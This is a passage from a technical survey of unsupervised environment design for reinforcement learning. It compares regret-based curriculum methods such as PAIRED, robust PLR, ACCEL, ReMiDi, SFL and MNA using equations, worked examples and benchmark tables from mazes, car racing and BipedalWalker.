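Mediratta and colleagues documented two ways this goes wrong. In mazes, the designer's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed before training was complete, leaving it with a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, the designer found tracks on which the antagonist did better than the student, and the student never caught up. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, but the gap between the two agents remained, so the designer kept earning reward from easy tracks. After 5 million steps, the student still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same data.

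### Keeping the best random levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which three of Jiang's group had introduced earlier, has no designer to train. It generates levels at random and keeps the most useful ones in a level buffer. Each episode has four steps:

1. With a fixed probability, the algorithm picks a level from the buffer, favouring levels with high scores. Otherwise it generates a new level at random.
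2. The student plays the level, and the algorithm updates the policy.
3. The algorithm computes a score from the episode, which estimates how much the student could still learn from that level.
4. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the algorithm finds the stored level that it is least likely to replay and replaces it if the new level has a higher score.

Random search works here because the buffer keeps the rare mazes that are useful. Suppose that one random maze in a hundred is useful to the student at its current stage. After 400,000 random mazes, a buffer with 4,000 places could be full of useful ones. Every replay would then give the student a useful maze, compared with 1% of the time when training on new random mazes.

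Scores go out of date as the student improves, so PLR also favours levels that it has not visited recently. The probability of replaying level *i* is

$$P_{\text{replay}}(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} \;+\; \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the level's score, and *h* either leaves the score unchanged or converts it to a value based on its rank. A smaller β concentrates replay on the highest-scoring levels. The current episode number is *c*, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the algorithm last scored the level. The weight ρ sets how much staleness counts.

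Suppose three levels have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the algorithm last scored them 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. If β = 1 and *h* leaves scores unchanged, ρ = 0.3 gives replay probabilities of 45%, 27% and 28%. Raising ρ to 0.7, the value Jiang and colleagues chose for car racing, changes them to 25%, 23% and 52%. The algorithm is now most likely to replay the level with the lowest score, because that score is the oldest.

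### Two estimates of regret

PLR scores a level using the value network that the student's learning algorithm already trains. This network predicts how much return the student will collect from its current state onward. Comparing those predictions with actual returns gives the score with almost no extra computation.

The original PLR scored levels by the average size of the prediction errors, whether the result was better or worse than predicted. Jiang and colleagues argue that this score may help train the value network quickly, but that it does not generally correspond to regret and can favour high-variance policies. They tested two replacements.

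Positive value loss counts only the errors where the student did better than predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max\left(\sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\ 0\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of steps in the episode, and $\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$ is the prediction error at step *k*, where *V* is the value network's prediction. The discount is γ, and λ controls how quickly later errors lose weight. If γ and λ both equal 1, the inner sum is the return from step *t* onward minus the prediction at step *t*.

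Maximum Monte Carlo replaces the latest return with $R_{\max}$, the highest return that the student has ever achieved on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

For example, the network might predict returns of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 over a three-step episode. The student's best return on this level so far is 0.9, and the only reward comes at the end. The scores below are for a success worth 0.6 and for a failure, with γ and λ equal to 1.

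| Outcome | Average error in either direction | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Return of 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.57 |

Positive value loss falls to zero when the student fails, even though the student has solved the level before. Maximum Monte Carlo stays at (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.57 in both cases because it still uses the return from the earlier success. If 0.9 is the best achievable return and the student's expected return at the start really is 0.2, the true regret is 0.7. In tasks with frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues use a simpler form of maximum Monte Carlo, $R_{\max} - V(s_0)$, which subtracts the predicted return at the start from the best return and would also give 0.7 in this example.

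Positive value loss is strongly biased because its targets depend on what the current policy achieves. Maximum Monte Carlo reduces that bias, but both can miss regret on solvable levels that the student has never solved. Jiang and colleagues tried both on each task and chose maximum Monte Carlo for PLR in mazes but positive value loss in car racing.

### Why training on less data can help

PLR trains the student on a mixture of replayed levels and new random ones. Training on the random levels favours good average performance on ordinary levels, which can conflict with minimising the worst-case regret. Jiang and colleagues analysed this conflict as a "dual curriculum game", in which two teachers, each with its own payoff, supply the two kinds of levels.

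The first teacher chooses the level with probability *p*, and the second chooses it with probability 1 − *p*. Let *B* be the largest possible difference between the two teachers' payoffs. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The theorem takes an equilibrium of this three-player game and combines the two teachers' strategies into a single mixture of levels. The student and this mixture then form an approximate equilibrium of three simpler games:

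- With the first teacher alone, ε is 2*B*(1 − *p*).
- With the second teacher alone, ε is 2*Bp*.
- With one teacher that maximises the weighted sum of both payoffs, ε is 2*Bp*(1 − *p*).

In PLR, the first teacher maximises regret by choosing replay levels, and the second draws levels at random. If returns always lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$ and $R^*$ is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, the student's policy π at equilibrium satisfies

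$$\max_{\theta}\ \text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)\ \le\ R^* + 2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but its wording and proof describe this upper bound.

The bound holds because, at equilibrium, the student cannot raise its expected return by switching policies. Suppose that another policy's average return on the first teacher's levels is *g* higher than the student's. Switching to it would gain *pg* on those levels and lose at most (1 − *p*)($B^+ - B^-$) on the random ones, so *g* is at most ($B^+ - B^-$)(1 − *p*)/*p*. When *p* is at least one half, this is no more than 2($B^+ - B^-$)(1 − *p*). When *p* is smaller, 2($B^+ - B^-$)(1 − *p*) exceeds the whole range of returns, so *g* cannot be larger. The first teacher presents the levels where the student's regret is highest. A minimax-regret policy has an average regret of at most $R^*$ on those levels,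 so the student's average regret there is at most $R^*$ + *g*.

In the maze, returns lie between 0 and 1. The student's worst regret is within 0.2 of the optimum when *p* = 0.9 and equals the optimum when *p* = 1. When *p* = 0.5, the replay rate in the experiments below, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret in the maze can't exceed 1.

Robust PLR (PLR<sup>⊥</sup>) therefore updates the policy only on replayed levels. The student still plays new random levels, but the algorithm uses those episodes only to compute scores. At a replay rate of 0.5, the student trains on only half of its experience.

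An example adapted from the paper shows how the discarded data can do harm. The student has to choose a policy without knowing which level it will face. There is one "left" level, one "right" level, and so many ordinary levels that a random draw almost always gives an ordinary one.

| Policy | Left level | Right level | Ordinary levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
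| Left compromise | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right compromise | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The regret-maximising teacher shows the left and right levels equally often. If half of training comes from this teacher and half from random levels, a specialist averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, while a compromise policy averages 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The student therefore learns to alternate between the two compromise policies, and its regret on the left and right levels is 0.7. If training uses only the teacher's levels, a specialist averages 0.5 and a compromise policy still averages 0.3, so the student alternates between the specialists. Its largest regret falls to 0.5, the lowest possible in this example.

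Like PAIRED's guarantee, this one holds only at equilibrium. It also assumes that the teacher finds the level with the highest true regret. In practice, the buffer contains only levels found by random search, ranked by estimated regret.

### Adding the learned designer back

Replay can also work with a learned designer. Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED) replaces the random generator in robust PLR with the PAIRED designer. When the designer generates a new level, the student and the antagonist play it without updating their policies, and the designer receives its usual reward. In the other episodes, each agent trains on a level replayed from its own buffer.

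Both teachers now maximise regret, so *B* is 0 in the theorem and the approximation error is zero for every value of *p*. At equilibrium the student has a minimax-regret policy. This guarantee would still hold if the agents also trained on new levels. The practical reason to avoid this is that the designer may produce poor levels for much of its training.

### Maze and car-racing results from 2021

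Jiang and colleagues trained agents in 15 × 15 mazes with at most 25 blocks and tested them on eight kinds of unfamiliar maze. They ran each method ten times, for 250 million steps per run. The table gives the mean return on four of the test mazes and the average over all eight.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | Return-minimising designer | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
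| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Perfect maze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of eight | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Robust PLR achieved the highest average with half as many policy updates as PLR. Its average rose to 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many updates as PLR had at 250 million. The reported statistical test compares the methods at equal numbers of updates, which means robust PLR had trained for twice as many steps. At equal numbers of steps, its advantage over PLR is only 0.1. Both versions of PLR also did better than PAIRED did after 3 billion steps in earlier experiments by Dennis and colleagues.

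The trained robust PLR agent roughly followed the right-hand rule, keeping the wall on its right until the goal appeared. This strategy works in many mazes, which helps explain why training on one set of layouts transferred to others.

Two details weaken the case for replay in these mazes. Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by checking performance on three of the eight test mazes. Replay also required more computation than domain randomization. Reaching 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED.

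The block budget mattered even more. With 50 blocks instead of 25, domain randomization and the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Random mazes with 50 blocks contain enough structure to train a capable agent. According to Jiang and colleagues, the domain randomization baseline in the original PAIRED experiments had only 25 blocks. The advantage Dennis and colleagues found for PAIRED may therefore have depended partly on a weak baseline.

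Car racing gave clearer results. Each level was a closed track defined by 12 control points, and the agent drove using a 96 × 96 pixel image. It earned a reward for each new section of track and received a small penalty at every step. After 5 million training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on 20 replicas of Formula One circuits. These circuits lie outside the design space because 12 control points cannot reproduce them.

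| Method | Mean return on 20 circuits |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 |
| REPAIRED | 293 ± 18 |
| Domain randomization | 341 ± 22 |
| PLR | 408 ± 12 |
| Robust PLR | 534 ± 7 |

Robust PLR beat PLR by a wide margin with the same amount of play and half the updates. This result is the strongest evidence for leaving random levels out of training. Robust PLR also tended to have higher minimum returns over ten attempts on each circuit. AttentionAgent, an earlier agent with a different network design, averaged 477 after 8.2 billion training steps, but that figure comes from a single training run.

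REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED, recovered most of the lost performance but still did worse than sampling tracks at random. In these two tasks, selecting good levels from randomly generated ones worked better than training a network to design them.

### Editing levels that are already hard

Random search becomes less effective as the design space grows. A hard maze often needs several walls in the right places. PLR cannot improve a partly successful layout, so it finds such a maze only when a single random draw places all of those walls correctly.

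Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, address this by editing levels from the buffer. Their method, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), extends robust PLR:

1. The algorithm fills part of the buffer with initial levels, such as empty rooms.
2. In most episodes, it replays a level with a high score and updates the policy.
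3. It then makes a few random changes to a copy of that level. In mazes, it adds or removes blocks or moves the goal.
4. The student plays the edited level without a policy update, and the algorithm estimates regret by positive value loss.
5. The edited level enters the buffer if its score is high enough. It can then become the starting point for further edits.
6. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm generates a new level and scores it in the same way.

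The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If moving one wall rarely changes a maze's difficulty by much, a small edit to a useful maze is much more likely to produce another useful maze than random generation is. Some edits will make the maze easier or impossible, but the resulting mazes should score too low to enter the buffer.

Difficulty can then build over many rounds of editing. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze lineage and tested policies saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. All four could solve the maze from generation 27, but only the two latest achieved a high return on the one from generation 63.

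Because new levels descend from old ones, the buffer can also become too uniform. In a small grid world with lava, one version of ACCEL had a buffer that held up to 4,000 levels and added no new random levels. Another had a buffer that held up to 10,000 and generated a new random level in 10% of episodes. In the smaller buffer, more of the top-scoring levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the agent trained with it did worse on test levels. The two versions differed in both buffer size and random sampling, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

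### What editing adds in mazes

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared methods on 12 kinds of test maze after 20,000 policy updates, with five runs per method. Domain randomization and robust PLR used a generator that placed between 0 and 60 blocks in each training maze. One version of ACCEL used the same generator, and another began with empty rooms.

The average solve rates were 62% for domain randomization, 71% for robust PLR, 88% for ACCEL with the shared generator, and 90% for ACCEL starting from empty rooms. Editing therefore accounts for almost all of ACCEL's gain over robust PLR in this task, and simple starting levels add little. ACCEL used 369 million steps in total and robust PLR used 327 million, so the comparison was close to even. PAIRED averaged 39%, but Parker-Holder and colleagues took that figure from the earlier experiments instead of training PAIRED again.

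A further experiment tested whether the edits themselves help or only the extra levels they provide. After 10,000 updates, ACCEL solved 79% of its tests. Replacing each edited level with another random level lowered this to 58%. Replacing the random edits with those of a learned editor, trained to raise the estimated regret, gave 74%. The difference between random and learned edits is small compared with the variation between runs, but the result gives no reason to prefer the learned editor, which is harder to train.

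The agents also faced 51 × 51 mazes, far larger than any they had trained on, with episodes of more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL solved 53% of these and robust PLR solved 25%. Success rates fell at 101 × 101, where the two versions of ACCEL solved 8% and 7%, and robust PLR and domain randomization each solved 4%.

### Walking over difficult terrain

BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that must walk across uneven ground. Eight parameters set the ranges of stump heights, stair heights and pit widths, the number of steps in a staircase, and the roughness of the ground. Randomly chosen terrain is often too hard for an untrained robot. A robot that falls receives a penalty of 100, so it may learn to stand still.

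Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 30,000 updates, or between 1 and 2 billion simulator steps. Their baselines included ALP-GMM, an earlier method that adjusts the distribution of terrain parameters based on the agent's recent performance. The table gives mean returns. The "hardcore" course combines several kinds of obstacle, while the stump, pit, stairs and roughness tests each have only one.

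| Test | ALP-GMM | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | ACCEL, random starting terrain | ACCEL, easy starting terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 302 | 262 | 304 | 317 | 318 |
| Hardcore | 30 | 24 | 83 | 163 | 236 |
| Stairs | 22 | 23 | 48 | 59 | 92 |
| Pit | 99 | 11 | 46 | 50 | 133 |
| Stump | −22 | −5 | 8 | 45 | 189 |
| Roughness | 45 | 52 | 127 | 212 | 249 |
| Average | 79 | 61 | 103 | 141 | 203 |

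PAIRED and the return-minimising designer averaged −3 and −6. ACCEL doubled the average of robust PLR, but less than half of that gain came from editing. With the same random starting terrain, ACCEL averaged about 38 points more than robust PLR, and starting with easy terrain added another 62. A developer who knows what an easy level looks like can therefore improve ACCEL's results considerably. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that easy levels may not always exist, since the simplest task for an agent may require a complicated environment.

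On the hardcore course, the ACCEL agent achieved a return of 236 while also learning to handle the individual obstacles. An agent with the same network and algorithm, trained for 1 billion steps on the hardcore course alone, achieved 239. In this case, training across the wider design space did little visible harm to the ACCEL agent's performance on the course. Neither agent reached the return of 300 that counts as solving it.

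Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an earlier method that evolves populations of terrains and agents together. Each POET agent specialises in its own terrain, while ACCEL trains one agent for all terrains. In a smaller, five-parameter design space, a growing share of the terrain in ACCEL's buffer met all three of POET's thresholds for extreme difficulty, which are for stump height, pit width and ground roughness. ACCEL did this without POET's explicit bonus for novel terrain. It also used far fewer simulator steps, although the paper gives the figure as less than 0.05% of POET's total in one place and less than 0.5% in another.

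Finding extreme terrain was easier than learning to cross it. On newly sampled terrain that met all three thresholds, ACCEL's agents succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 2% for ALP-GMM and 1% for robust PLR. On six terrain settings that POET had solved, ACCEL's average success rate ranged from 0% to 12%. This second test was harder for ACCEL than for POET, because each POET agent had to solve one fixed terrain, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random terrain in every trial.

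### Making the learned designer more stable

By 2023, robust PLR and ACCEL were the leading methods. Mediratta and colleagues used them as baselines to test whether three changes to PAIRED's training could make its learned designer competitive.

One change was to add an entropy bonus to the learning objective, which encourages the designer and both agents to keep trying different choices. The bonus is meant to stop the designer from settling on a few layouts.

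Another change was to let the student learn from the antagonist. When the antagonist can already drive a track, the student can copy its behaviour instead of discovering it by trial and error. The method adds a penalty to the student's usual loss for differing from the antagonist:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\phi) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi'(a \mid s)\ \|\ \pi^{\phi}(a \mid s)\right)\right]$$

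Here $\pi^{\phi}$ is the student's policy with parameters φ, π′ is the antagonist's policy, and the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action distributions. The student and antagonist can also copy each other.

The following solve rates are averages over 12 test mazes, with five training runs per method and a budget of 25 blocks.

| Method | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
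| PAIRED with one-way copying | 18% |
| PAIRED with two-way copying | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and two-way copying | 39% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way copying | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The entropy bonus nearly doubled PAIRED's solve rate. Copying without the bonus lowered the solve rate slightly, but one-way copying with the bonus helped. The best combination came close to robust PLR.

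The best combination differed between tasks. In car racing, the entropy bonus with two-way copying outperformed robust PLR on the Formula One circuits. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus alone worked best and greatly narrowed the gap to ACCEL. PAIRED's poor performance was therefore partly due to how researchers trained the designer. The learned designer still demanded more work, because a developer has to train an antagonist as well and find the right combination for each new task.

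The third change replaced the learned designer with ACCEL's random editor but kept PAIRED's estimate of regret. This version did worse than ACCEL in both mazes and BipedalWalker. Mediratta and colleagues take the maze result to suggest that positive value loss selects better training levels than the difference between two agents' returns. If so, PAIRED's difficulty came partly from its estimate of regret, and a better designer would not fix that part.

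### Choosing the task together with the level

Each of these experiments keeps one task fixed, whether that is reaching the goal, completing the lap or walking forward. A more general agent has to follow different instructions, so the adversary has to choose a task as well as a level. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that most random pairs of instructions and levels were impossible, so they extended environment design to choose the two together.

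Replay helps more in such a design space than in a maze. If only 2% of random pairs are solvable, a student that trains on random pairs spends 98% of its updates on unsolvable ones. A robust replay method would still generate random pairs, but only to score them, and accurate regret estimates would keep the unsolvable ones out of the buffer. Editing could help further, because adding a step to an instruction the student can already follow, or a wall to a level where the instruction is possible, is more likely to produce a solvable pair than drawing a new instruction and level at random.

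## When does regret-based training stall or mislead?

Replay and editing both train the student on the levels where its estimated regret is highest. This helps when the student can still lower its regret on those levels, but on some levels further training can't lower it. The estimates can also be wrong, the student and adversary may never converge, and training on too many hard levels can teach the student the wrong probabilities for what it will encounter. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these problems, though some give up the worst-case guarantee that made regret attractive.

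### Regret that training cannot remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with two levels, one with the goal at the end of the left arm and one with it at the end of the right. The student cannot see which arm holds the goal, and it earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best possible return on each level is 1, so a student that always turns left has a regret of 0 on one level and 2 on the other. A student that turns at random has an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on both levels, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

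Suppose the design space also contains ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. A student that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 there. Its largest regret is still the 1 from the T-mazes, so it already has a minimax-regret policy. The adversary maximises regret by showing each T-maze half the time, so the student never practises the ordinary mazes, which it could learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It happens because the student's view is limited. If the student could see the goal, it would bring its regret on the T-mazes to zero, and the adversary would switch to the ordinary mazes.

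Their remedy is a stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which comes from solving a series of games:

1. The student and the adversary play the ordinary regret game to equilibrium. In the example, the adversary ends up showing only T-mazes.
2. The method freezes the student's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. The adversary loses access to those levels and plays a new regret game on the rest. The student can change only the behaviour that is not frozen.
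4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 until every level has appeared in some adversary's mix.

If Θ′ is the set of levels already used and $\mathcal{T}_{\pi}(\Theta')$ is the set of histories that policy π can produce on them, the student's new policy has the form

$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_{\pi}(\Theta') \\ \bar{\pi}(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

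where $\bar{\pi}$ is free to vary. Every policy in the series is still a minimax-regret policy. Its regret on the levels already used stays the same, because its behaviour there is the same. Its largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise, because the student always has the option of keeping its old policy.

Freezing the student's earlier behaviour can make it perform worse on other levels. If an ordinary maze begins with the same view as a T-maze, the student has to act there as it would in the T-maze, even if another action would be better. Its worst case on the remaining levels is therefore the best it can achieve while keeping its earlier behaviour, but a student free to change that behaviour might do better.

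The Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi) algorithm implements this criterion approximately. It runs robust PLR on one level buffer for a fixed time and treats the result as an equilibrium. It then starts another buffer and rejects any level that looks the same to the student throughout as a level in an earlier buffer. A single network plays all the levels, and the algorithm updates it only on the parts of an episode that the student can tell apart from earlier levels. ReMiDi uses a handful of buffers, such as four, in place of the full series.

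Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR, and gave both methods the true regret so that estimation errors played no part. When the adversary could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on the ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on from T-mazes to ordinary mazes and did much better on the test mazes.

A game with 64 levers shows the failure more clearly. One lever is correct, and the adversary decides whether the student can see which. The student earns 1 or −1 when the answer is visible and 10 or −10 when it is hidden. The best policy for hidden answers is to guess, which averages 10 × 1/64 − 10 × 63/64 ≈ −9.7, for a regret of about 19.7. Regret with a visible answer cannot exceed 2, so the adversary gains nothing by showing it. Students trained with ReMiDi and robust PLR both guessed correctly about once in 64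 attempts when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's student always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR's student still failed.

The result also held for four simulated robots. In these tests, the adversary could replace the walking task with one that required an arbitrary action the robot had no way to know. With the ant robot, the average return on the walking task was 257 for ReMiDi and −50 for robust PLR. With the walker, it was 344 for ReMiDi and 126 for robust PLR.

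These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but Beukman and colleagues designed them to have irreducible regret, and they concede that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing methods measure regret imperfectly, so the adversary does not choose only the highest-regret levels. Better estimates of regret could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur on which levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but most realistic environments would require a learned model.

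### Estimates that favour mastered levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether the usual scores pick out useful levels. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot steers to a goal using laser range readings. Using their best agent trained by PLR with maximum Monte Carlo, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1 and compared each level's score with how often the agent solved it.

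Maximum Monte Carlo scores rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret falls as the agent succeeds more often. The scores were also unrelated to whether the agent solved a level only sometimes. Positive value loss was a little better at finding such levels, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes these errors, because both scores depend on its prediction of the return, and a robot with a narrow view of its surroundings cannot predict its return well.

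They propose scoring levels by learnability instead. If the student solves a level with probability *p*, its learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement. This is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. For a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, learnability and regret compare as follows.

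| Success rate *p* | True regret, 1 − *p* | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two scores are similar for levels the student has mastered and differ most for levels it always fails. Selecting levels by learnability excludes these failed levels, both the impossible ones and the solvable ones that the student can't solve yet.

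The method is called Sampling For Learnability (SFL). With its default settings, it generates 5,000 random levels, plays each for 2,000 steps, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 policy updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random levels. SFL then builds a new set. Each search takes 10 million steps of play, which is practical in simulators that run thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor but could take too long in slower ones.

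### Testing on the worst levels

Hand-designed test mazes are a poor measure of worst-case performance because there are only a few and somebody chose them. Rutherford and colleagues therefore introduced the worst-fraction measure that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues later used. To compute it, they generate 10,000 random, solvable levels and let the agent attempt each one ten times. They select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates, have the agent play those levels again, and report the average success rate from the new attempts. At α = 1, this is the agent's average success rate on its own worst 100 levels.

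The second round of attempts matters because using the first set would count bad luck as weakness. An agent that solves a level half the time will succeed two or fewer times in ten attempts about 5.5% of the time, so about 550 of 10,000 such levels would look very hard by chance.

On single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL was clearly better when only the worst fraction of levels was counted, across a wide range of fractions. In mazes, most methods tied on the hand-designed tests, but SFL again did significantly better on the worst levels. SFL also beat the other methods on JaxNav with several robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules change between levels.

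A control experiment suggests that regret itself was a sound target and that the problem was poor estimates of it. Rutherford and colleagues replaced learnability with 1 − *p* and allowed only solvable levels, which makes the score close to true regret. This version matched SFL on single-robot JaxNav. Without the filter it did poorly, because an impossible level also has *p* = 0 and gets the highest score. In practice, nobody can filter out all the impossible levels in a large design space, and learnability is useful partly because it needs no filter.

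The test samples 10,000 mazes from the same random generator that supplies the training levels, so rare kinds of maze may not appear in it. SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

### Two new scores from 2026

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, kept regret as the target but looked for a better way to estimate it. Positive value loss is high when the student does better than its value network predicted, but on hard levels the student tends to do worse than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one high return, which is also rare on a hard level. The score they propose, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), instead targets levels where the student does worse than predicted.

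Suppose nothing in a level moves at random and the student reaches a state from which its policy earns 0.8 on average. A policy that repeated the same moves and then carried on as before would also average 0.8, so the best achievable return is at least that high. If *V* is the exact value of the student's policy, then for any episode

$$\text{Regret} \ \ge\ \max_{t}\left(\gamma^{t} V(s_t) + \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{k} r_k\right) - V(s_0)$$

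For example, if γ = 1 and the predictions are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 over a failed episode that earns no reward, the bound is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Positive value loss with λ = 1 is 0, because the student did worse than predicted at every step.

In practice, *V* is a learned prediction, and if it were too high, the inequality would no longer hold. MNA reduces this problem by averaging estimates made over different numbers of future steps. It also gives a score of zero to any level that the student has never solved, so an overestimate cannot give an impossible level a high score.

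Mead and colleagues combined MNA with a new kind of learned designer called dynamic environment generation (DEGen), which builds the level while the student explores it, filling in each tile as it comes into view. The designer gets a reward for each stretch of the episode instead of a single reward for the finished maze, and it doesn't generate tiles that the student never sees.

They tested both ideas in ordinary mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door. The student can ignore the key in most random layouts, so levels that teach its use are rare. All the test mazes with a key required the student to use it. The table gives average solve rates over eight runs.

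| Method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes, 13 × 13 | Key mazes, trained at 17 × 17 | Key mazes, trained at 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | | |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | | |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | | |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | | |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | | |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
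| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

Changing only the score raised PLR's performance from 29% to 84% in the small key mazes. With either of the older scores, PLR did worse than domain randomization, so using a bad estimate of regret can be worse than using none. DEGen tied with PLR at 17 × 17 and clearly beat it only at 21 × 21, where useful random levels are scarcest. It also took about 26 hours to train, compared with 7 for PLR.

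MNA's advantage did not extend to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into storage places, where ACCEL did better with maximum Monte Carlo. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so Mead and colleagues suggest that a score biased towards easier levels may help. SFL had a success rate above zero on only 2 of the 20 test puzzles.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, dropped regret altogether. They score a level by how far one training update on it moves the policy's parameters. Let *J*(θ) be the student's objective on the level, where θ now stands for the policy's parameters. After a small gradient step of size α, from θ to θ′ = θ + α∇*J*(θ), the improvement is approximately

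$$J(\theta') - J(\theta) \ \approx\ \nabla J(\theta)^{\top}(\theta' - \theta) \ =\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

The algorithm plays a level, makes a trial update, measures the squared distance and discards the update. Scoring a level this way takes one episode and requires no estimate of the best return.

On 12 test mazes, PACE's interquartile mean solve rate, the average of the middle half of the results, was 96.4%, against 80.8% for the best baseline, PLR. In Craftax, a survival game with many floors and enemies, PACE's normalised score was 0.694 against 0.618 for robust PLR, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The baselines did not include SFL or MNA. The interquartile mean is a poor guide to robustness because it leaves out the worst quarter of results. The optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a target, includes those results. It was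 17.2% for PACE and 29.9% for the best baseline.

The derivation assumes an exact gradient and a plain gradient step, and Yuan and colleagues present it only as motivation. When the gradient is estimated from a few attempts, noise also lengthens the step. The expected squared length of the estimated gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise, so a level can score highly just because its outcomes are erratic.

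Selecting levels by learnability or parameter change would not fix regret stagnation. A student that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability, 0.25. Each T-maze also produces a large parameter change towards choosing its correct arm, although the changes for the two arms cancel out over training. SFL would still spend half its training on random levels, so the student would make some progress on ordinary mazes.

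### When the training game converges

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ReMiDi assume an equilibrium, but training can drift far from one, as it did in Mediratta and colleagues' car-racing experiments. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the payoff, which has many local peaks and valleys in the parameters of both PAIRED's student and its designer because both are neural networks. Optimisation theory offers few guarantees for such games.

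Their solution is to simplify the adversary. Instead of a network that builds levels, it is a list *y* of probabilities over a fixed set Λ of *N* levels. The student has parameters *x*, and the game is
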